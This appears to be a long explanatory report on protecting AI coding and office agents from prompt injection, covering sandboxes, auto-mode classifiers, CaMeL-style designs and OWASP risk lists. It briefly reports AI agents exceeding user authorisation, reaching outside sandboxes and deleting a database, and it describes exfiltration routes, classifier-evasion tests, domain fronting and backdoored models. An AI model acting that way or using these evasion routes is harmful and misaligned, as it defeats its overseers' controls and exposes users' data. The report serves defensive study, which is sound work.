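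Requiring the user's approval doesn't help when an attacker has fooled the user. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a request to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine set-up work, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The employee ran it. When the company repeated the request 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them would have stopped the theft.

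### File isolation and network isolation

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. Commands run inside it without approval, and the agent has to ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84% in the company's own use. Other users may see a smaller reduction, depending on how often their work involves files and websites outside the sandbox.

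The sandbox relies on restrictions built into the operating system, using Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. File isolation limits a command to writing in the project folder and a few other places. Network isolation blocks direct access to the internet, so the command has to connect through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against an allow-list. The list starts empty, and the user adds addresses as needed. Both restrictions also apply to any program the command starts, so a script can't get round them by launching a second script.

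A sandbox that restricts only file access or only network access can still leak data. If the network is open, a malicious command can send out anything it can read, such as the private keys a developer uses to log in to other computers. If the network is blocked but file access is not, the command can change a file that the computer will later run outside the sandbox. For example, many systems run a start-up script whenever the user opens a new terminal window. If the command adds a line to this script, that line will later run with normal internet access and can send out the data.

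Claude Code's file isolation restricts writing more than reading. Anthropic warns that, by default, a sandboxed command can read most of the files on the computer, including those that contain passwords and keys. Unless the user also blocks commands from reading those files, only the network restriction prevents a command from sending a key elsewhere.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands, the kind a developer would type into a terminal. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A command could therefore read a key inside the sandbox, and the agent could put that key in the address of a web page it fetches with another tool, much as Copilot leaked data through the address of an image. The sandbox wouldn't stop that fetch, though the permission rules might.

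Claude Code's sandbox is also off until the user turns it on. It doesn't work directly on Windows, and if a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside. Companies can disable these exceptions for their staff.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox for Codex that is on by default, with no network access and permission to write only in the active workspace. The cloud version connects to the internet to install the project's dependencies, then deletes any passwords the user supplied for the installation and, by default, goes offline before the agent starts work. Codex normally searches a stored index of web pages instead of live ones, which makes it harder for an attacker to expose it to a new injection.

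These defaults are safer but cause more interruptions. In an illustrative sample from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions had to leave the sandbox, and many such actions are ordinary network requests. OpenAI's network policy for its own employees' use of Codex allows the destinations they are expected to need and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### From a restricted process to a virtual machine

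To open a file or send data, a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The levels of isolation differ mainly in what separates the agent's programs from the kernel of the computer they run on.

Under operating-system restrictions, such as those in Claude Code's sandbox, programs run on the computer's normal kernel, which blocks the calls that the rules forbid. The programs run at almost full speed.

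A container gives programs their own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. They can't see a folder on the computer unless the developer mounts it, or makes it available inside the container. But their system calls still go to the same kernel that runs everything else, so malicious code that exploits a flaw in the kernel could get out. The developer can reduce this risk by removing administrator powers from the container, making its system files read-only and blocking system calls that the agent doesn't need. The developer also chooses which folders to mount and which network addresses to permit, so one container may be much safer than another.

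gVisor adds a user-space kernel, which is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the real kernel. Malicious code would have to defeat gVisor first, and would then still have only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* puts the cost at almost nothing for pure calculation and about double the time for simple system calls. Work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower. That matters for programming, because installing and building software often involves thousands of small files.

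A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor uses processor features to isolate the machine from the host computer. Malicious code that takes over this kernel must still exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the software that emulates disks and network cards, to reach the host. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, omits most of that emulation software. It can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

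The table gives Anthropic's own ratings:

| Level | Separate kernel? | Strength | Cost in speed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | No | Good | Very low | Low |
| Container | No | Depends on the set-up | Low | Medium |
| gVisor | Yes, as an ordinary program | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium |
| Virtual machine | Yes | Excellent if set up correctly | High | Medium to high |

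Anthropic uses three of these levels in its own products. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Claude Code's local sandbox restricts processes, and Anthropic assumes that a developer can judge the remaining requests. Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic doesn't expect an office worker to know what a shell command will do.

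Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond at all. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the model outside and kept running code inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor what happened in the virtual machine, because the isolation that contains the agent also keeps monitoring programs out. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent in real time.

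Willison (2026) complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for users to know how much to trust them, and praises Anthropic's documentation as an exception.

### One malicious project under three set-ups

Suppose a developer downloads a project from the internet and asks a coding agent to get it running. The project's installation notes contain an injected instruction to run an extra script that collects passwords and keys and sends them to the attacker. If the model follows the instruction and nobody stops the command, what the attacker gets depends on the set-up.

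With no sandbox, the script can do whatever the developer's account can. Anthropic warns that an approved command can write anywhere that account can, even though Claude Code's own file tools ask before leaving the project folder. The attacker gets the developer's login keys, cloud credentials and personal documents. The script can also install a program that starts whenever the developer logs in, so deleting the project wouldn't end the attack. The stolen keys may then open the company's servers or let the attacker publish software in the company's name, as someone did with Cline's credential.

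Now suppose the developer runs the agent in a container but mounts the whole home folder, so that the usual tools and settings work, and leaves the network open. The attacker still gets nearly everything they got before, because developers usually keep their keys, credentials and documents in the home folder, and the script can send them out. If the folder is writable, the script can also change the terminal's start-up file, so that the attacker's code runs outside the container the next time the developer opens a terminal, without exploiting a kernel flaw. The container still protects the operating system and other users' files, but these are usually less useful to someone stealing data.

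OpenAI gives a similar warning about running Codex inside a development container with Codex's own sandbox turned off. A malicious project can steal anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI advises doing this only with trusted projects.

In a stricter container, the developer mounts only the project folder and permits connections only to a short list of addresses, such as the model's provider and a software package registry. The script finds no login keys and can't connect to the attacker's server. The attacker, who wrote most of the project, can still change it and read anything the developer has added to it. Developers often save a database password in a project's settings file. The script could read that password, and could send it out if one of the permitted addresses accepts uploads from strangers.

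The agent also needs a credential to use the model. The developer can keep it outside the container, where a proxy adds it to each request, so the script never has access to it. Running the finished project outside the container is also dangerous, because the attacker's code would then have the developer's full access.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that an attacker could exploit through a downloaded project, without fooling the model, before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a start-up command listed in the project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading those settings. The built-in sandbox doesn't cover such start-up commands, but a container around all of Claude Code would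 have confined them. Anthropic recommends an outer boundary of this kind for unattended work.

### What isolation leaves exposed

A sandbox can't protect data that the task needs. An agent that corrects customer records has to be able to read and change them, so an injected instruction can make it change them wrongly. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the agent only some of the records or by testing it on invented ones first, but any real records it has to correct will still be exposed.

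Data can also leave through a permitted address. An outside researcher demonstrated this to Anthropic with Cowork, which needed access to Anthropic's servers to work. The attack used a file containing hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. When a user put the file in Cowork's folder, Claude followed the instructions, read other files there and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were a permitted address. EchoLeak had similarly used Teams to get data past Microsoft's allowlist.

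Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of allowed addresses as permission to use every function available there, rather than just as a safe destination. Cowork's new proxy rejects requests carrying any key other than the one issued for that session. The hypervisor and other well-tested parts of the system had worked as intended, but the earlier proxy, which Anthropic had written itself, failed. The company advises other developers to be wary of their own custom components.

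Large public sites are a particular problem for allow-lists. A developer may need to allow access to GitHub to download code, but an attacker can have an account there. Claude Code's standard proxy checks only the site name a program gives and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to give a permitted name and reach a different site, a trick called domain fronting. A stricter proxy can decrypt and inspect the traffic, but it takes more work to set up, and some programs won't connect through it.

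Isolation doesn't fix a poisoned model either. A short allow-list can block a backdoor that downloads an attacker's program, but not one that makes the model write code with a hidden security flaw, because the sandbox permits writing code in the project folder. The flaw leaves the sandbox when the developer publishes the software, so the developer has to find it by reviewing and testing the code. Restarting in a new container doesn't help if the model is the same.

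Anthropic's testers have also found models reaching outside a sandbox in order to complete a task.

### Auto mode and its errors

Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action should go ahead. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August. It is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation, although a company can turn it off. It works in four steps:

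1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, except very broad ones such as permission to run any Python program. It then lets through most file reading and most edits in the project folder.
2. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might contain a persuasive excuse, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an injection.
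3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If it would block the action, it reviews the same information again with written reasoning before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A prompt injection probe separately checks what the tools return, and adds a warning if it finds a suspicious instruction.

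Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's error rates at launch. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own programming sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user had authorised. Because the last figure is based on only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

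The quick first check missed only 6.6% of the real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check made auto mode much less annoying but somewhat less safe. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change isn't permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

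By August, Anthropic had better results. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers had seen, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The safety company Apollo Research also wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, which cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. These tests used different actions from the March tests, so they don't show that the 17% miss rate has fallen to 7%.

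Two other comparisons are less convincing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users choose their mode, and some may choose manual approval because the work is risky. In an outside test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to prevent.

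The evidence therefore supports auto mode for people who would otherwise approve nearly everything. Anthropic conceded in March that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, examines only requests to leave the sandbox. In a sample of 720 requests, it approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report that, on artificial tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 0.7% of injection attacks that tried to run outside code or steal data. When attacks that delete or alter data were included, it missed 9.8% of injections, though the researchers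 thought most of those misses were not serious. Testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the researchers don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

Codex and Claude Code differ mainly in what happens to a bad command that no reviewer stops. In Codex's default set-up, a command that stays in the sandbox can't use the network or write outside the workspace. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a command that the classifier misses runs with the user's full access. Turning on the sandbox helps, but in auto mode the classifier can still allow a single command to reach new network addresses. A fixed boundary requires Anthropic's "strictAllowlist" setting, which blocks sandboxed commands from reaching any address that isn't already on the list.

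## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions: the CaMeL design

A sandbox that lets an agent send email can't stop it from putting confidential information in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. Preventing this requires software that records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes such a system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Its design assumes that any model that reads untrusted text may follow instructions in it, and limits what can happen as a result.

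### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads them instead. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a label. The privileged model can use that label to have the summary shown to the user without reading it.

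In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan before any untrusted text arrives, as a program in a restricted form of Python. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains this with the paper's own example, a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The user adds that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the plan might be:

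```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, runs the plan one line at a time. It calls the tools, passes the notes to the quarantined model and stores the answers.

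The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, these record the value's sources and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its restrictions. If the program combines a and b to make c, then:

- sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)
- readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

For example, if Alice and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. This technique is called information-flow tracking and is decades older than language models. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

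### An injected address in the meeting notes

Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the meeting notes to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model follows it and returns the wrong address, but it has no tools, so it can't do anything else. The privileged model never reads the notes, so the attacker can't add a step to the plan, such as searching the mailbox for passwords.

With Willison's two models alone, the attack would still work, because the last line of the plan would send the document to whatever address the quarantined model had returned. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw and designed CaMeL's tags to fix it. The tags record that the address came from the notes. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) describes a policy that stops the agent from sending a document to an address from an untrusted source unless the recipient already has permission to read it. The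 attacker doesn't have permission, so the interpreter blocks the email or requires the user to confirm it.

Bob's real address would also have come from the notes, so the policy stops the legitimate email too, unless Bob can already open the document. The user then has to approve the email, and a user who approves without checking the address could still send the document to the attacker.

The attacker can also make changes that the policy permits. They could change the document's name in the notes so that Bob receives a different file that he is allowed to read. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, the attacker could make the summary false.

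### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The tools the agent calls, and their order, must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one. CaMeL also enforces its policies on every tool call.

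The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and that the policies are correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues also treat tool descriptions as trusted, so the guarantee does not cover the WhatsApp attack, which relied on a malicious tool description, although a policy on recipients might still have stopped it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that data can still leak through side channels or through a combination of steps that the policies permit individually.

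An attacker who can choose which branch of a plan runs can have considerable control over the agent. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies off on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any tool. Two attacks succeeded this way without altering the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found a related weakness in a version for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice misled the agent, and an added check of the page's structure caught only a simple form of this attack.

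Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking itself. Suppose a program starts by marking a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the mark as secret. A later line can then email an outsider whenever the mark is present, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write such a program, because only the privileged model writes code and it doesn't read the attacker's text. But CaMeL's tracking can still miss a leak, and nobody has proved the whole system sound. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its central security properties with the proof checker Lean.

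The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An injected instruction in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The second agent included it in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their wider tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none succeeded with separate channels.

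### The cost on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which some of them had helped create. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. The test places injections where a stranger's text would appear, such as the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), software then checks the state of the simulation, such as whether money has moved, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

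Aktagon gives the paper's main result as 77% of tasks completed with CaMeL, against 84% for an agent with no defence, a difference of about seven of the 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues report that the original tests recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had replaced. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the test wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

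Other researchers have measured a much larger drop in task completion. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports that CaMeL reduced completed tasks from 66.3% to 43.1% with Qwen3-max. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. Both papers propose rival defences, and CaMeL's code had to be adapted to run in the *SecureClaw* tests. The choice of model probably matters too, because CaMeL relies on the privileged model to write a correct program without seeing the data.

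The policies account for much of the drop in completed tasks. When Garby and colleagues turned them on for the banking tasks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 37.5% of its tasks, about half as many as before. The fixed plan already stopped most attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a step that no sensible plan for the task would include. The other 47 depended on the policies. A company could therefore get much of the protection from the plan alone and keep strict policies for the most dangerous tools, such as payments.

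### When the next step is in an email

The main objection to CaMeL is that many useful tasks depend on text the agent finds while doing them. If a user asks an agent to update some software by following the instructions in John's email, the privileged model can't write the plan without reading the email. It could write a loop that accepts any instruction, but that would give control to whoever wrote the email.

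The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 such tasks and 560 attack cases, covering GitHub, shopping and daily life. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes its tasks as longer than AgentDojo's, with legitimate third-party instructions that the agent has to follow. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks. *Kairos* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn comparison because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

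The score of zero probably overstates the problem. Ma and colleagues count 22 of the 60 requests as naming the action and every value it needs, so a fixed plan should complete some of them. Three of the five researchers who developed ROPE also helped create AgentDyn, and ROPE suits AgentDyn's tasks well. But the objection is sound, and several designs from the second half of 2026 try to address it. They let the agent read untrusted text and choose its own steps, then check the values in each action before it runs.

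### ROPE, ToolFence and SPILLWAY

ROPE restricts where each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, may come from. Before the agent starts, a model called the router reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and chooses the permitted sources for each value. These can be the request itself, protected fields in the user's records, or a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, such as a particular person's email account. Ordinary software then blocks any action with a sensitive value that doesn't appear in a permitted source. Rewording an injection can't change this decision, because the software checks where the value appears, not how persuasive the text is.

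ROPE would normally refuse to send Bob's document if his address appeared only in the notes, because anyone might have edited the file. In a similar example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill. The supplier's account number appears only in the bill, so ROPE blocks the payment even if the number is genuine. In their tests without attacks, ROPE refused an action in 96 failed tasks, 83 of them for the same reason.

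In the standard attack tests, 51 attacks got past ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a legitimate recipient. The remaining seven used a value that the user had left entirely to an untrusted source.

ToolFence turns each request into a set of narrow permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use that tool, and the source of each sensitive input. For example, the agent might have permission to make one $100 payment to a company called BillPay. Software would block a payment to anyone else, or a second payment to BillPay. If the agent needs a step that the permissions don't cover, a separate model reviews the proposed step and can add a permission.

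This makes ToolFence more flexible than ROPE, but also easier to mislead in some cases. A permission could require Bob's address to come from the notes, which would stop an attacker who emailed a false address. It probably wouldn't stop an attacker who had edited the notes, because the false address would then come from the permitted source. ToolFence is also faster than CaMeL. In the tasks Li and colleagues timed, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

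SPILLWAY (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses the structure of the data that tools return. For example, a mail program returns the sender's address in a separate field from the message body, and an attacker can usually write only the body. SPILLWAY lets an action go to a recipient whom the user named or whose address came from such a field. It normally refuses a recipient whose address appears only in ordinary text, though some fixed rules allow exceptions. A separate filter removes text that looks like instructions before the agent reads it. A small model can overturn some refusals, but never when the recipient's address was in text the filter removed.

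SPILLWAY would at first refuse Bob's address because it appears in the text of the notes, but one of the exceptions or the small model could allow it. An attacker might exploit this by replacing Bob's address in the notes with a false one. Because this adds no instruction, the filter might find nothing to remove, and the small model would have no obvious way to tell that the address was false.

The table shows each design's effect on ordinary tasks without attacks, and on the attack success rate per attack case:

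| Design and test | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as tested by Li and colleagues (AgentDojo, Qwen3-max) | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| ToolFence (AgentDojo, Qwen3-max) | 66.3% | 64.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| SPILLWAY (AgentDojo, average of three small models) | 54.0% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 0% |
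| ROPE (AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini) | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, and each team tested its own design. SPILLWAY's filter includes a rule for the exact format of AgentDojo's standard attack, which helps it on this test. But in a separate test on one of the three models, its recipient check stopped every attack without the filter. SPILLWAY's score also leaves out attacks that only send false or harmful text to a legitimate recipient.

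Lim and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn with the same router that Ma and colleagues had used. They found that attacks succeeded more often than ROPE's creators had found, including 4.4% of the time on the shopping tasks. They also found that agents using SPILLWAY completed more tasks under attack. Neither team is a neutral judge of the other's work.

The zeros in the table come from tests with fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed that stopping such attacks is weak evidence of security. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE against a program that rewrote its injections in response to the defence, but the rewriting made little difference. Lim and colleagues replayed attacks that other researchers had developed against different targets. One set succeeded 0.6% of the time on average, and another 1.4%. ToolFence did worse against attacks that spread their goal over many steps. With Qwen3-max,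 29.4% of these succeeded, compared with 76.3% against an undefended agent.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can also reduce the risk without tracking data at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes limiting what an agent can do until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections. Under the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

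- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, if a task requires all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, for instance by approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's three dangerous conditions, but its last property also covers agents that an attacker could use to delete files or make payments.

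Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. Its developer could follow the rule by having it write drafts for the user to send. CaMeL would let the assistant send messages itself, but someone would have to write policies about who may receive what information. The Rule of Two is much easier to apply, and a manager can check that it is being followed without reading code.

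It is also less precise. Conffab describes a diagram that labels any combination of two properties "safe", which is too strong. Cline's sorting agent might have satisfied the rule because it appeared to have no sensitive access, yet it gave an attacker a way to reach the publishing credentials. An agent with no private data can still do harm if it can change something other people rely on.

### A partial version in Chrome

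Google has adopted part of the idea in Chrome, whose AI agent can browse the web for the user. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's goal. Google says the critic was "inspired partially by" CaMeL and the two-model design that preceded it. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. 9to5Google reports that if the critic rejects an action, the agent has to revise its plan, and that after repeated failures the agent returns control to the user.

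Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's planning model reads web pages while it decides what to do, and Google acknowledges that this makes it vulnerable to injection. The critic can veto a bad action, but it is also a language model making a judgement, so it can't guarantee control-flow integrity. It should be good at catching an agent that tries to open a bank's website while looking for a recipe. A payment to the wrong account during a purchase the user requested would be harder to catch, because making a payment fits the user's goal.

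Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. This limits where the agent can send data even if the critic misses an injected instruction, but the agent can still misuse a site that the task requires.

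## How newcomers are taught about the three attacks

Newcomers are less likely to start with a design like CaMeL than with a ranked list of risks, a comparison with an older attack, or a game in which they try to fool a chatbot. The lists cover all three attacks, but the comparisons and games are mostly about prompt injection.

### Two top-ten lists

The best-known lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit whose top ten risks for web applications are a standard reference in software security. In 2023 it published its first list for applications that use language models. The latest edition came out in August, and OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to it. OWASP added a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025.

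Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the new edition, explains how OWASP divides the subject. The first list is for software that uses a model as a component, and the second is for models that act by calling tools and keeping memories. Many products do both, so the same attack can appear on both lists under different names:

| Attack | LLM applications, 2026 | Agentic applications |
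|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1, prompt injection | 1, agent goal hijack |
| Tool misuse | 3, excessive agency | 2, tool misuse and exploitation |
| Training-data poisoning | 5, data and model poisoning | No entry of its own |

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines the sixth entry on the agentic list, memory and context poisoning, as corrupting what an agent has stored, such as its memory or the documents it searches. That includes the "Summarize with AI" buttons that write to an assistant's memory, but not training-data poisoning, such as the 250 documents that plant a backdoor. The fourth entry, on supply chains, covers cases where a company installs somebody else's poisoned model.

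Sotiropoulos (2026) argues in *Agentic Security* that memory should be taken seriously because developers increasingly adapt an agent by adding to its memory instead of retraining it. Risks that used to come from fine-tuning now arise while the agent is in use, and an attacker who can get text into the memory doesn't need access to training data.

The entries also overlap within a list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses EchoLeak as its example of goal hijack. On the other list, EchoLeak fits prompt injection (first), sensitive information disclosure (second) and improper output handling (tenth), which now covers programs that automatically fetch an image named in a model's answer. Those three entries describe how the attack got in, what data was exposed and how the data got out, so a reader who treats the list as ten separate dangers would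 count one leak three times.

### What a high rank means

Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM list relied on expert opinion. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, the experts' vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter.

Prompt injection is the top entry on OWASP's list, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

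OWASP's explanation may be right, but the count would also be low if few people were attacking, or if people recorded incidents by their result, such as a data leak, rather than by the attack. The searches of the public web found mostly crude and harmless injections, which fits a small number of attackers at least as well as it fits OWASP's explanation. Vulnerability databases are also a poor record of harm, because they list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry but no known victims.

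The final order also can't be just a weighted average of the two rankings. With OWASP's weights, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. That would have put it behind sensitive information disclosure, which came second and on which Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed. OWASP must have combined the figures in some other way or made an allowance for prompt injection.

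Conversely, experts ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. It ended up seventh.

Data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth in the ranking only because excessive agency rose from sixth to third, so the drop is not evidence that poisoning has become rarer.

The agentic list has no comparable weighting. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of its ten entries, which shows that those six risks can occur but not how often. Both lists give a sensible order for studying the subject, but they are a worse guide to what a particular company should fix first. Poisoning is a greater risk for a hospital that trains its own model than fifth place suggests, and excessive agency matters little for a chatbot with no tools.

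### The comparison with SQL injection

Introductions often explain prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection, since in both attacks text supplied as data acts as a command. David C argued in a December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre that this comparison is dangerous, having noticed that many security professionals with web application experience assumed the two attacks were alike. Someone who assumes this will expect a fix like parameterised queries, which language models don't have, and may build a system that is safe only if such a fix exists.

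The objection is sound, but it applies more to the remedy suggested by the comparison with SQL injection than to the description of the attack. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison and still treats defence as a trade-off between stopping attackers and serving users, so the comparison need not mislead a reader who knows its limits. It also works better for a whole system than for a model. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives, much as a parameterised query fixes the command before the user's input arrives.

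David C also draws on the history of SQL injection. Attackers were using it by the late 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had dealt with the risk. Defaults became safer only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

### The confused deputy

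David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into acting on their behalf. EchoLeak fits this comparison well because the attacker couldn't open the company's files, but Copilot could, since it worked with the employee's permissions.

This comparison leads people to ask what the deputy is allowed to do, which is more useful than asking how to make it impossible to fool. David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to the company's files as soon as it read a stranger's email. That would have prevented the leak, but it would also have blocked an honest request to check a customer's emailed question against the order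 records.

In ordinary software, a developer can fix a confused deputy by making it check whose authority each request carries. A language model can't check this reliably, so David C calls it "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The comparison also doesn't fit every case. Nobody tricked the PocketOS agent that used a token it had found to delete a database. A model with a backdoor responds to the trigger because it was trained to, not because it is confused about who is giving the orders. Someone who hides text in an apartment listing gets a biased recommendation without using anyone else's access.

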